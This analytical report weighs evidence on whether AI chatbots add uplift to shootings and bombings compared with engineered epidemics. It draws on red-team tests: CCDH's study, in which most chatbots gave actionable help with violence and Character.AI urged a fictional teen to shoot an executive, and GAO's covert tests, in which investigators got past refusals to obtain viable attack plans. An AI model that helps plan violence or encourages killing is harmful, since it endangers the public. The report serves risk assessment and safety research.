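Wells asked only whether attackers *could* have obtained the same help elsewhere, but uplift depends on whether they *would* have. Suppose a plotter could learn everything he needs from a public library, but finding and understanding it would take two months, and he would lose interest after two weeks. If a chatbot shortens the work to a week, the attack happens only because of the chatbot, even though it told him nothing secret. We can't tell from the public cases how common such people are.

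### Ten chatbots and 720 responses

Researchers have also tested chatbots directly. CCDH and the broadcaster CNN ran one of the largest such tests, and CCDH's *Killer Apps* summarises the results with the claim that eight in ten chatbots were regularly willing to help users plan violent attacks.

IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) reports that researchers created accounts for two invented 13-year-olds, one in the United States and one in Ireland, and collected 720 responses from 10 chatbots across 18 scenarios. The scenarios included school shootings, stabbings, political assassinations and bombings of places of worship. The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* (2026) reports that the invented teenagers showed clear signs of mental distress before asking about past attacks, and then about targets and weapons.

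Across 10 chatbots, about 75% of responses gave "actionable assistance" and 12% discouraged violence, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude refused in 68% of cases, as DIGIT reports, and discouraged the user in 76%.

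Claude's figures also affect the averages. If each chatbot gave 72 responses, Claude produced about 55 of the roughly 86 discouraging responses in the test. The other nine chatbots together discouraged violence about 5% of the time.

CCDH counted a response as a refusal only if the chatbot explicitly declined and gave no potentially actionable information, according to MEXC. This strict definition of refusal makes the definition of help broad. In one exchange, ChatGPT gave campus maps of a high school to a user who had shown an interest in school violence. It should not have done so given that interest, but schools often publish their own maps, so these may have added nothing to what a pupil already knew or could find.

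Some of the most worrying results are cases in which a chatbot actively encouraged violence. Security Management reports that Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, did this in seven of its responses, about a tenth of the total. Once it suggested that a user shoot the head of a health insurance company. The usual objection, that the information was already public, doesn't apply here because search engines don't urge users to kill. The researchers used fictional teenagers, so they could not test whether such a reply would influence a real teenager in distress.

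Gizmodo called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. The test used only four responses per scenario, and CCDH campaigns for tighter control of technology companies. But the difference between Claude and Perplexity is so large that it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also shows that developers could do much better than most did when the researchers ran the test in late 2025.

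### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, announced in July 2026, covered 27 models. The organisation judged about a third of their responses usable, less than half of the 75% in the CCDH test.

The two tests covered different models, and "usable" to someone planning terrorism is a different standard from "potentially actionable" for a troubled teenager, so the two percentages do not show that chatbots became safer between the tests. An overall rate also depends on which models the testers include. With 27 models, a rate of one third could mean that nine help every time and 18 never do, or that all of them help a third of the time. The first case would be more dangerous if an attacker can choose freely among models, because he would only need to find one of the nine.

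### The Government Accountability Office's four attack plans

GAO instead tested whether an investigator who kept trying could get a complete attack plan. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan requested the study.

Investigators chose the four platforms using survey and web traffic data, then randomly assigned two to the mass-casualty scenario and two to the electrical-grid scenario (MeriTalk, 2026). Both platforms in the mass-casualty scenario suggested an explosive device in a vehicle. In the grid scenario, one suggested a drone attack and the other a firearms attack. GAO doesn't say which platform produced which plan.

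All four platforms at some point refused, removed material or suspended an account. Investigators got past these safeguards and obtained a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. The plans named specific places, and three of them also suggested a time, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who said the suggested explosives would detonate and the attacks on the grid would have an effect.

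GAO judged the plans "largely viable", but they contained mistakes. One proposed a date when no event was scheduled, and others relied on inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK. An attacker who followed such a plan without checking it could easily fail. GAO said it had assessed whether the information would help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed. It did not test every instruction, and it altered some checks for safety.

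The investigators were also unusual users. According to MeriTalk, they supplemented the chatbots' responses with outside sources and their own experience. They knew what a workable plan looks like, so they could tell useful answers from bad ones. A beginner might not be able to, which was one of the problems in the laboratory trial of novices.

GAO reported that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The "weeks or months" is an untested estimate, because GAO never timed anyone making the same plans without AI. Experienced investigators with a search engine might have needed only a few days.

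### How the companies replied to GAO

Anthropic made the most important objection, that GAO did not compare the platforms with ordinary search and so did not measure uplift. The company also objected to comparing platforms that GAO had given different scenarios. GAO agreed that its tests covered only one point in time, were too few for statistical significance and could not be used to rank the platforms.

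Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument, but the argument is correct about uplift. Without a baseline, nobody can say that the uplift was zero either. The argument also doesn't address GAO's other finding, that all four companies' safeguards failed against a determined user. Anthropic said it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes that any single one can fail.

OpenAI argued that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contribution to the plans from information supplied by investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information usable in an attack. OpenAI's point matters as much to an assessor as Anthropic's, because if the investigators supplied the difficult parts themselves, a beginner would have ended up with a much worse plan.

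OpenAI also reviewed 325 responses and found that three fell short of its policies, according to IBTimes UK and FedScoop. It said its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the requests that had led to those three. OpenAI ran this check itself, and nobody outside the company has verified it.

Three bad responses out of 325 is less than 1%, yet GAO said it had ended up with a viable plan. Those three responses may have contained the crucial information, or the plan may have consisted mostly of answers that OpenAI considers acceptable individually, or of the investigators' own work. In each case, the share of bad responses is a poor measure of the danger. A persistent user also gets many chances. If a chatbot gave a harmful answer to 1% of requests at random, someone who made 325 requests would have about a 96% chance of getting at least one.

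Google said that its policies prohibit such use and that its models had improved since the tests. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, also said it had strengthened its protections. It added that GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company considers less risky than free or foreign ones. That explains why its system was less strict with the investigators, but it would also be less strict with an American attacker who had a paid account.

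### Why a willing chatbot may give no uplift

These tests measured what chatbots would provide, and that can come apart completely from uplift.

Suppose one chatbot answers every question about an attack, but only with what the first page of search results would have shown. Another refuses 95% of the time, but in the remaining 5% it solves a problem that had held the attacker up for weeks. A test like CCDH's would rank the first chatbot last and the second well ahead of Claude, even though only the second makes a successful attack more likely.

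One chatbot's refusal also matters less when other chatbots will help. In the CCDH test, a user whom Claude refused could have gone to Perplexity, which helped every time. Claude's refusals kept Anthropic from contributing but may not have changed what the user could do.

Ahmed has replied to the objection that chatbots only repeat what is on the internet. Discussing a different CCDH study, on drugs and suicide, he said that a chatbot's answer is "synthesized into a bespoke plan for the individual", as PBS reports, and that users see AI as a trusted companion. These reasons also apply to violence, and both are reasonable hypotheses about why a chatbot might be more dangerous than a search engine. The first is about planning and the second about motivation, and researchers could test the first fairly directly.

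### What a controlled trial would need to measure

A trial would randomly assign people without relevant training to plan an invented attack using either the internet alone or the internet and AI. A third group could use AI without its safeguards, which would show how much the safeguards reduce AI's uplift. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which tools each person had used. Gupta and colleagues have already used much the same method for CBRN scenarios.

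The trial would have to record several outcomes:

- the share of participants who finish a workable plan, which bears on *p*
- the hours they need, which would test GAO's claim about speed
- the serious errors in each plan and whether the participant notices them
- the number of people the attack would probably kill, which bears on *d*
- the chance that police would discover the preparations

The last of these could cancel out some of the others. A plan that is better on paper might require more purchases or travel, giving police more chances to notice it.

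Bombings would need a practical test as well, since someone who writes a good plan may be unable to build the device. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make bombs, but they could set a harmless construction task of similar difficulty, as Hong and colleagues did for laboratory work. They would have to show that the two tasks were similarly difficult.

The number of participants a trial needs depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. If 30% of people without AI produced a workable plan, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. It would need about 3,800 in each group to detect a rise from 10% to 12%. That smaller rise caused 99 added deaths a year in the invented example, so a trial of ordinary size could find no significant effect even when AI was adding dozens of deaths.

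No trial of this kind can measure willingness to kill. Paid volunteers don't want to hurt anyone, so they can't show whether a chatbot would keep an angry person committed to a plan or talk him out of it. It would be unethical to test this by giving would-be attackers a chatbot that encourages them.

To study motivation, researchers will have to rely on case files and chat logs, for example by comparing plotters who used AI with plotters who did not. Age could easily distort this comparison, because security services foil a much larger share of the plots that involve minors. If young plotters use chatbots more, plots with AI would fail more often even if AI helped every plotter. Researchers would have to compare people of similar age, with similar weapons and targets. More than 30 cases are public, which is too few for that.

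An assessor would also need to know what share of attackers use AI. If AI raises an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 12% but only three in ten attackers use it, the average across all attackers rises to 10.6%. That share will probably grow as chatbots replace search engines, so the added deaths could increase for several years even if the models don't improve.

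## Comparing the expected added deaths

Researchers have estimated how many deaths AI might add through epidemics, but there is no comparable estimate for shootings, stabbings and bombings. An assessor can still compare the two by calculating how much deadlier AI would have to make conventional attacks to add as many deaths as experts expect it to add through epidemics.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

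The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The institute asked them how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It also asked how their answers would change in 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular capability by early 2026.

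Without any such condition, the median expert gave a probability of 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants thought AI would not reach this level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

A later survey by the same institute suggests that the yearly risk is still below 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report asking 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a similar question. The median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the survey took place several months after o3 had matched the virologists. The new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which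 should have raised the answers slightly.

The two surveys asked different people, so the results need not agree exactly. Conditional forecasts may also be a problem. Someone who expects a capability after 2030 but is asked to imagine that it exists in early 2026 may infer that AI in general is advancing much faster than they thought. They would then raise their forecast because of everything else such an AI could do, and the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would overstate the effect of troubleshooting skill.

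#### How the laboratory trial changed the forecasts

Parry and colleagues' forecasters later learned the results of the trial with 153 novices, in which AI made no significant difference to how many completed the core tasks. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second time, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

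The forecasters also considered a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of beginners with AI succeeded, against 5% of those without it, their median forecast would be 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would therefore only about double the forecast risk, perhaps because laboratory work is only one of the barriers an attacker faces. They didn't expect an increase that large soon. Their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

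The forecasters behind these medians disagreed widely. Before the trial results came out, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

"Human-caused" also includes accidents such as laboratory leaks, which AI could make more common by bringing more inexperienced people into laboratories. Because some of the forecast deaths would come from such accidents, the forecasts are somewhat too high for comparing attacks.

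### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked a much broader question. They recruited 272 experts on AI risk for a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

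Each participant rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the five years to 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

On average, the experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were. They gave a related category, "weapons and cyberattacks", a 21.0% chance. Both estimates fell to 12% if companies and governments instead made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

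If the risk were the same every year, 21.5% over five years would be about 4.7% a year. That is about three times the 1.5% in the forecasting study, for a death toll at least ten times as large. But an assessor can't calculate expected deaths by multiplying 4.7% by a million, because a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would also count as a catastrophe. "Dangerous capabilities" also includes deception, persuasion and hacking as well as help with weapons, and the harm may come from an AI system acting on its own.

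The study also can't show which kind of attack worries experts more. Its "Weapons and cyberattacks" category combines malware, autonomous weapons, CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives, and its severity scale is very coarse in the middle. A truck bomb that killed 150 people would be on the same level as an attack that killed 900,000.

The percentages are probably too high to use as literal probabilities. Even assuming practical safety efforts, the experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, including the risk that AI systems work less well for some groups of people than for others. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They note that specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme events than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried about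 it. The results still show that these experts rank weapons and dangerous capabilities among the most serious risks from AI.

### How much conventional violence would have to rise

The forecasting study is easier to use because it specifies a death toll. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points, and 1.2% of 100,000 deaths is 1,200 expected added deaths a year.

Terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2025, so AI would have to raise terrorism deaths by about 21% to add as many. Measured against the 19-year average of about 8,400 deaths a year, the rise would be 14%. Homicides of all kinds kill roughly 450,000 people a year worldwide, so a rise of less than 0.3% would be enough.

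The percentage by which AI would have to raise deaths from conventional attacks to match the expected added deaths from mass-casualty attacks is 80 times higher if we count only terrorism than if we count all homicides. Since terrorism is too narrow a category and homicide is too broad, suppose a tenth of homicides involved enough planning for AI to help. AI would then have to raise deaths from those attacks by 2.7%.

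These percentages are averages over all attackers, including those who never use AI. If attackers who used AI accounted for three in ten terrorism deaths, the deaths they caused would have to rise by about 70% to produce the overall 21% increase. In Western countries alone, where terrorism killed 57 people in 2025, AI would have to multiply deaths by more than 20 to add 1,200.

Deaths in the known cases are far below this level. Even if AI had caused all of the 70 or so deaths in Tech Against Terrorism's count, that would be about 6% of the 1,200 expected from epidemics in a single year. But those 70 deaths actually happened, while the 1,200 is an average over many possible years, nearly all of them without such an epidemic.

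A one-fifth rise in terrorism deaths could also be hard to notice. The yearly total fell by more than a third between 2023 and 2025, and wars and insurgencies can easily change it by that much. Researchers would have a better chance of seeing AI's effect in a narrower group of attacks, such as those by individuals in peaceful countries.

### What happens if the forecast is wrong

The table repeats the calculation with different assumptions. The first three rows use the rise of 1.2 percentage points, or a tenth of it. The next two use the rise from 0.3% to 0.7% that Parry and colleagues' forecasters would expect if a trial found a fivefold improvement. The last row uses a scenario from the 2025 study in which safeguards are in place.

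| Assumption | Rise in yearly probability | Expected added deaths a year | Matching rise in terrorism deaths | Matching rise in homicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast, 100,000 deaths | 1.2 points | 1,200 | 21% | 0.27% |
| Forecast ten times too high, 100,000 deaths | 0.12 points | 120 | 2% | 0.03% |
| Original forecast, 1 million deaths | 1.2 points | 12,000 | 215% | 2.7% |
| Fivefold improvement in the laboratory, 100,000 deaths | 0.4 points | 400 | 7% | 0.09% |
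| Fivefold improvement in the laboratory, 1 million deaths | 0.4 points | 4,000 | 72% | 0.9% |
| Safeguards in place, 100,000 deaths | 0.1 points | 100 | 2% | 0.02% |

If the forecast is ten times too high and the epidemic kills a million people, the two errors cancel and the result is again 1,200. An assessor therefore needs fairly accurate estimates of both numbers.

The forecasting question set 100,000 deaths as a minimum, so the average epidemic that met it would kill more people. Righetti's central estimate for a deliberate epidemic is 2.5 million deaths. At that size, a rise of 1.2 percentage points in the annual risk would add an expected 30,000 deaths a year, more than five times the number of people terrorists killed in 2025.

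Righetti estimates that AI would raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase of 12,000. He asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to check his work, and their median estimates were 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 8,000 with it, an increase of 6,000. If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, Righetti's total would reach 50,000, with a 90% range from 3,000 to 984,000.

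The choice of average also affects the comparison. Expected deaths are a mean, but forecasters' answers are usually reported as medians, which ignore how high the highest answers are. If three forecasters say 0.01%, 0.3% and 3%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 1.1%. The choice of summary figure also matters within a single model. Righetti reports the median result of many simulations, 14,000 deaths a year with capable AI, but multiplying his central estimates for the probability and the death toll gives about 26,000. The mean is the right average for calculating expected deaths, though one badly mistaken forecaster can change it a lot.

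The last row starts from a different scenario, in which AI lets half of non-experts make an influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to get round safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. With both measures, the expected added deaths fall from 950 a year to 100. An assessor should use the 100 to judge how much danger remains and the difference of 850 to judge how much the measures help. Someone who sees only the 100 might wrongly conclude that biological safeguards are a low priority.

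Added deaths from conventional attacks could plausibly match those in the rows that need a 2% or 7% rise in terrorism deaths. In the earlier example where three in ten attackers use AI, the average chance of success rises from 10% to 10.6%, a proportional rise of 6%. If terrorism deaths rose by the same proportion, there would be about 335 more a year. To match the rows with a million deaths, AI would have to increase terrorism deaths by at least 72%, and nothing in the record so far suggests an effect that large.

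### Attackers who switch weapons

So far the calculation treats the two kinds of attack as separate, but some attackers choose between them. When AI makes a harder weapon look feasible, an attacker may give up a simpler plan that would probably have killed someone and then fail at the harder one. This substitution can reduce or even reverse AI's effect on deaths.

In the invented example, with AI available, a conventional attacker has a 12% chance of killing five people, or 0.6 expected deaths. A mass-casualty attacker has a 0.2% chance of success. If a successful mass-casualty attack kills 100 people, that is 0.2 expected deaths, so each attacker who switches from conventional to mass-casualty weapons lowers expected deaths by 0.4. If it kills 100,000, each switch raises expected deaths by 199.4. Switching makes no difference to expected deaths if a successful mass-casualty attack kills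 300 people.

Substituting a mass-casualty weapon for a conventional one lowers expected deaths for some weapons and greatly raises them for others. A would-be bomber who spends a year failing to make a chemical weapon may kill fewer people as a result. Aum Shinrikyo might have killed more people in Tokyo with explosives than it did with nerve gas, although nobody can know what else it would have done.

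Even a tiny chance of causing an epidemic adds more expected deaths than a conventional attack. Righetti assumes that capable AI would double attempts among people without a laboratory biology doctorate. If his rates apply to everyone in those groups, that means fewer than three more attempts a year worldwide. If all of these people would otherwise have carried out a conventional attack that killed 14, as in San Bernardino, their switching would prevent about 36 deaths. He estimates thousands of added deaths from epidemics.

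But the epidemic estimate depends heavily on how many people are assumed to try. Removing the assumption that AI doubles this number cuts the increase in probability under Righetti's central estimates roughly in half. About half of the added risk in his model therefore comes from AI changing what people attempt, which no laboratory trial measures, and the rest comes from AI making them more likely to succeed.

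Some of the people who switch to a biological weapon and then give up would probably return to guns or explosives. AI would then have delayed a conventional attack without preventing it. The delay might still save lives, because it gives police more time and the attacker more chances to make a mistake.

Safeguards can cause substitution in the other direction. If a developer stops a model from helping with biological weapons, some would-be attackers will lose interest in violence and others will choose an easier weapon. The number of deaths prevented is the number expected from the biological attack minus the number expected from whatever the person does instead. This subtraction hardly matters for attacks that would cause an epidemic, but it could cancel the benefit of preventing a chemical attack that would probably have failed.

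### Why fixed probabilities misdescribe attackers

The usual way to calculate the chance of a rare disaster comes from engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, which broke a possible accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. This works for equipment because its parts don't plan, so strengthening a pipe doesn't make the valve beside it more likely to fail.

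An attacker may switch weapons if one is blocked. Suppose that of 100 attackers, 60 choose bombs and 40 choose guns, and that one in ten succeeds with either weapon. Police then find a way to stop every bombing. In a model where the probabilities of choosing each weapon are fixed, the number of successful attacks falls from ten to four. If everyone who would have used a bomb switches to a gun, it stays at ten. The real number would probably be somewhere in between, since some people can't get a gun and others would give up.

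In the formula, *s* (the share of attackers who choose a method) depends on *p* (the chance of success) for every available method. An assessor who changes *p* for biological weapons but not *s* assumes that no attacker switches methods in response. This mistake could make AI look safer than it is, if better biological help leads more attackers to choose biological weapons. It could also make safeguards look more effective than they are, if people whom a chatbot refuses find another way to kill.

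Experts were arguing about whether these methods suit terrorism long before capable chatbots existed. In a 2008 review that Righetti cites, the US National Research Council called for changes to the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment. Righetti also notes that the researchers Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached vastly different conclusions. The literature he reviews recommends simple models, a written discussion of the threat alongside the numbers, and estimates from experts who disagree with one another. These practices make the assumptions easier to see, but the assessor still has to decide how attackers would respond.

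Forecasts of the final outcome partly avoid the problem. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of an epidemic, forecasters could allow for attackers changing their plans without giving a separate number for it. But nobody can tell whether they did, because a forecaster who ignored substitution and one who considered it carefully may both answer 0.3%.

### What the existing AI risk models cover

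SaferAI, the research organisation that scored companies' frameworks, has developed one of the most detailed methods for estimating AI risk in numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose attack scenarios that represent a wider area of risk, by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of passing each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
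3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose evidence of what AI can do, such as scores on a test.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each of the numbers.
6. Combine the experts' ranges in many simulated runs to get a range for the total harm.

Most developers' assessments lack the fifth step, which connects a test score to harm. With it, a company could say, for example, that a model with a certain score has a 10% chance of causing more than $1 billion in damage a year. Regulators could compare that estimate with a limit, and researchers could later check it against what happened.

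The organisation has applied the method in detail only to cyberattacks, where harm is measured in money. In seven of the nine models Murray and colleagues built, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage, though they advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about chances of success. This is relevant to violence too, because quantities such as the number of attackers or deaths matter most when comparing an epidemic with a bombing, and unlike probabilities they have no fixed upper limit.

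None of these models covers conventional attacks. SaferAI intends its method for the four risks named in the EU Code of Practice. Righetti's model covers epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. Jackson and colleagues limited their review to cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and some forms of loss of control. They list comparing areas of risk as one of the main uses of such models, but comparing these risks with shootings and bombings would first require a model of those attacks.

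SaferAI's method could also be used to model conventional attacks. The third step, estimating the risk without AI, would be far easier than for biological weapons, because databases contain many thousands of conventional attacks. A researcher could choose a few scenarios, such as a lone gunman in the United States and a vehicle bomb in a European city, and use deaths as the unit of harm. But the method estimates each scenario separately, so the researcher would have to account for attackers who switch between scenarios. Otherwise, the model would treat a bomber who becomes a gunman as two unrelated people.

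Jackson and colleagues describe an alternative, the Bayesian network, in which each variable can depend on others. It could represent how an attacker's choice of weapon depends on how difficult each weapon is. But a standard network allows influence in only one direction, so it can't directly represent a cycle in which attackers respond to safeguards and developers respond to the attackers. Larger models also need many more judgments about how the variables are related, since going from five variables to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. Most current models assume that the variables are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

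The baseline for conventional attacks may also become harder to establish. As attackers come to use AI as routinely as search engines, investigators will have fewer cases without AI to compare against. They could use attacks from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but wars, policing and gun laws have changed since then. The largest gap in the evidence is in the fifth step, because no trial has yet measured how much a chatbot's answers raise the chance that a shooting or bombing succeeds.

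## Arguments over which attacks should come first

No trial has measured how much AI adds to shootings and bombings, so nobody can yet calculate which attacks deserve more attention. Even people who agree on every fact can set opposite priorities, because they disagree about what to compare. Some would rank attacks by expected deaths. Others would start with attacks that could devastate a whole society, or with those that are already killing people. Still others would count only what AI adds to existing tools.

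### Ranking attacks by expected deaths

An assessor who ranks attacks by expected deaths treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 deaths as equal to 100 certain deaths. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied this reasoning to American counter-terrorism, measuring losses in dollars. They multiplied the probability of a successful attack by the losses it would cause and by the share of the risk that a security measure removes, then compared the result with the measure's cost.

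They found that officials often neglected the probability of an attack. The US Department of Homeland Security frequently gave a possible target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, then added up to 20 for likelihood. A target that nobody would ever attack could therefore score 80 out of 100. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability have a similar gap, because they require a plausible path to severe harm but no estimate of how likely that harm is.

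In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) calculated that the United States would have to face 300 attacks a year on the scale of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, or 30 on the scale of the 2005 London bombings, to justify an extra $75 billion a year in security spending that halved the risk. They considered such numbers implausibly high.

Mueller and Stewart's method doesn't always favour guarding against small attacks, however. They put the losses from a nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station in New York at $5 trillion, equal to the losses from 10,000 Boston bombings. The same spending would be worthwhile if, without it, the country would suffer one such bomb every 33 years. They give the nuclear threat low priority because they think terrorists are very unlikely to be able to carry out such an attack. Someone who accepted their method but thought AI had made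 one much easier could give the threat high priority.

Deaths are also an incomplete measure of harm. The 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas, killed thirteen people, and the Boston bombing killed three. But Mueller and Stewart estimate the losses at $100 million for Fort Hood and $500 million for Boston, where the search for the bombers closed many businesses. Ranking the two attacks by total losses instead of deaths would therefore put Boston first.

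The main difficulty is estimating the probabilities. Mueller and Stewart point out that insurers do this, and calculated from the 2009 price of terrorism cover that insurers put the yearly chance of an attack on a given property below one in 30,000. But insurers had decades of bombings to learn from, and the federal government had promised to help cover very large losses. Deliberate epidemics have no comparable record, and forecasters' estimates of the probability of a human-caused epidemic differ by a factor of 200 or more.

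### Putting catastrophes first

AI developers mostly start with the worst harms. OpenAI justifies this by the size of those harms, and its criteria also prioritise harms that nobody could stop in time.

In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned that some AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures, according to Peter Bergen, a terrorism researcher writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Bergen takes the warning more seriously than earlier alarms about terrorists' weapons because it comes from the industry rather than from politicians. But executives have an interest in such warnings too, since calling a product dangerous also advertises how powerful it is.

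The important difference between an epidemic and a shooting is whether people can contain the harm after the first deaths. Police can usually end a shooting within hours, whereas an epidemic may spread for years and disrupt hospitals, schools and trade far from where it began. Irreversibility alone can't distinguish the two, because every death is irreversible.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives three reasons for taking extra precautions against catastrophic harms. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And for some dangers, nobody can assign a probability.

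One rule for dangers of unknown probability is *maximin*, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which a person who chooses option A will either receive $100 or be shot, and a person who chooses option B will receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities has good reason to choose B, but A might be the better choice if it paid out 99.99999% of the time.

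Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one worst case is far worse than the other and avoiding it costs fairly little. Otherwise it can be ruinous. He imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and just as many lesser dangers, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on one catastrophe and have nothing left for even the most likely of the lesser dangers. A developer that assigned all its terrorism specialists to pandemics could make the same mistake on a smaller scale.

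Forecasters give a wide range for the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic, so the risk isn't completely unknown. Sunstein suggests break-even analysis for such cases. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safeguards. The first would prevent 20 deaths a year from bombings, and the second would make an epidemic that kills 100,000 people less likely. The second saves more lives on average if it lowers the yearly probability of the epidemic by more than one in 5,000. The developer only needs to know whether the reduction is above or below that figure.

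### Neglecting the probability

Sunstein also wrote the best-known account of how a focus on worst cases can go wrong. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that people who feel strong emotions concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. In one experiment it describes, people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful electric shock. The median payment to avoid the loss was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. The probability made far less difference to what people would pay to avoid the shock. In another study, people would pay about the same to insure against a risk of one in 100,000 as against one in 10 million.

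A demonstration for American officials shows how this could affect AI policy. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026), an opinion piece for TIME, describes how Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes to a government building beside the White House in 2023. They contained ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and he said a chatbot had given him the recipe. The test tubes made a pandemic easy to imagine, but officials couldn't tell from them how likely anyone was to succeed in making the virus.

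Probability neglect can also make people ignore small risks. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. Sunstein thinks an individual may reasonably ignore a risk of one in 500,000, but a regulator shouldn't if 200 million people face it, because about 400 of them would die. A developer with hundreds of millions of users is in a similar position to the regulator.

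Conventional attacks can also lead people to neglect probability. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, observes that people often worry more about terrorism than about everyday risks that are statistically larger. A bomb at a concert is at least as easy to picture as an epidemic. Sunstein's argument therefore supports estimating probabilities for both kinds of attack, but doesn't by itself show that developers have the wrong priorities.

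### Starting with the harm that has already happened

People who distrust forecasts often prefer to start with the attacks terrorists actually carry out. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, writing in the West Point journal CTC Sentinel (2026), argue that many of the threats people expect from generative AI are still hypothetical and based on worst-case speculation. Terrorists have historically preferred technologies that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) likewise says that guns, homemade bombs and vehicles appeal to terrorists because they work.

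Bergen notes that the man who killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016 had no training from a terrorist group. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the FBI concluded that their sender was a biological weapons researcher for the US government. Islamic State, at its height, had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, but it produced only weak mustard gas. When its predecessor in Iraq added chlorine to its bombs, the explosions killed people, not the gas, according to the CIA officer who led operations against the bombers.

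Ignoring this record can itself lead to deaths. Bergen argues that after 2001 the Bush administration became so preoccupied with terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction that it went to war in Iraq over weapons that did not exist. The war and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians. The example shows that a precaution can do more harm than the danger it was meant to prevent, although making a chatbot refuse questions about viruses is a much smaller step than an invasion.

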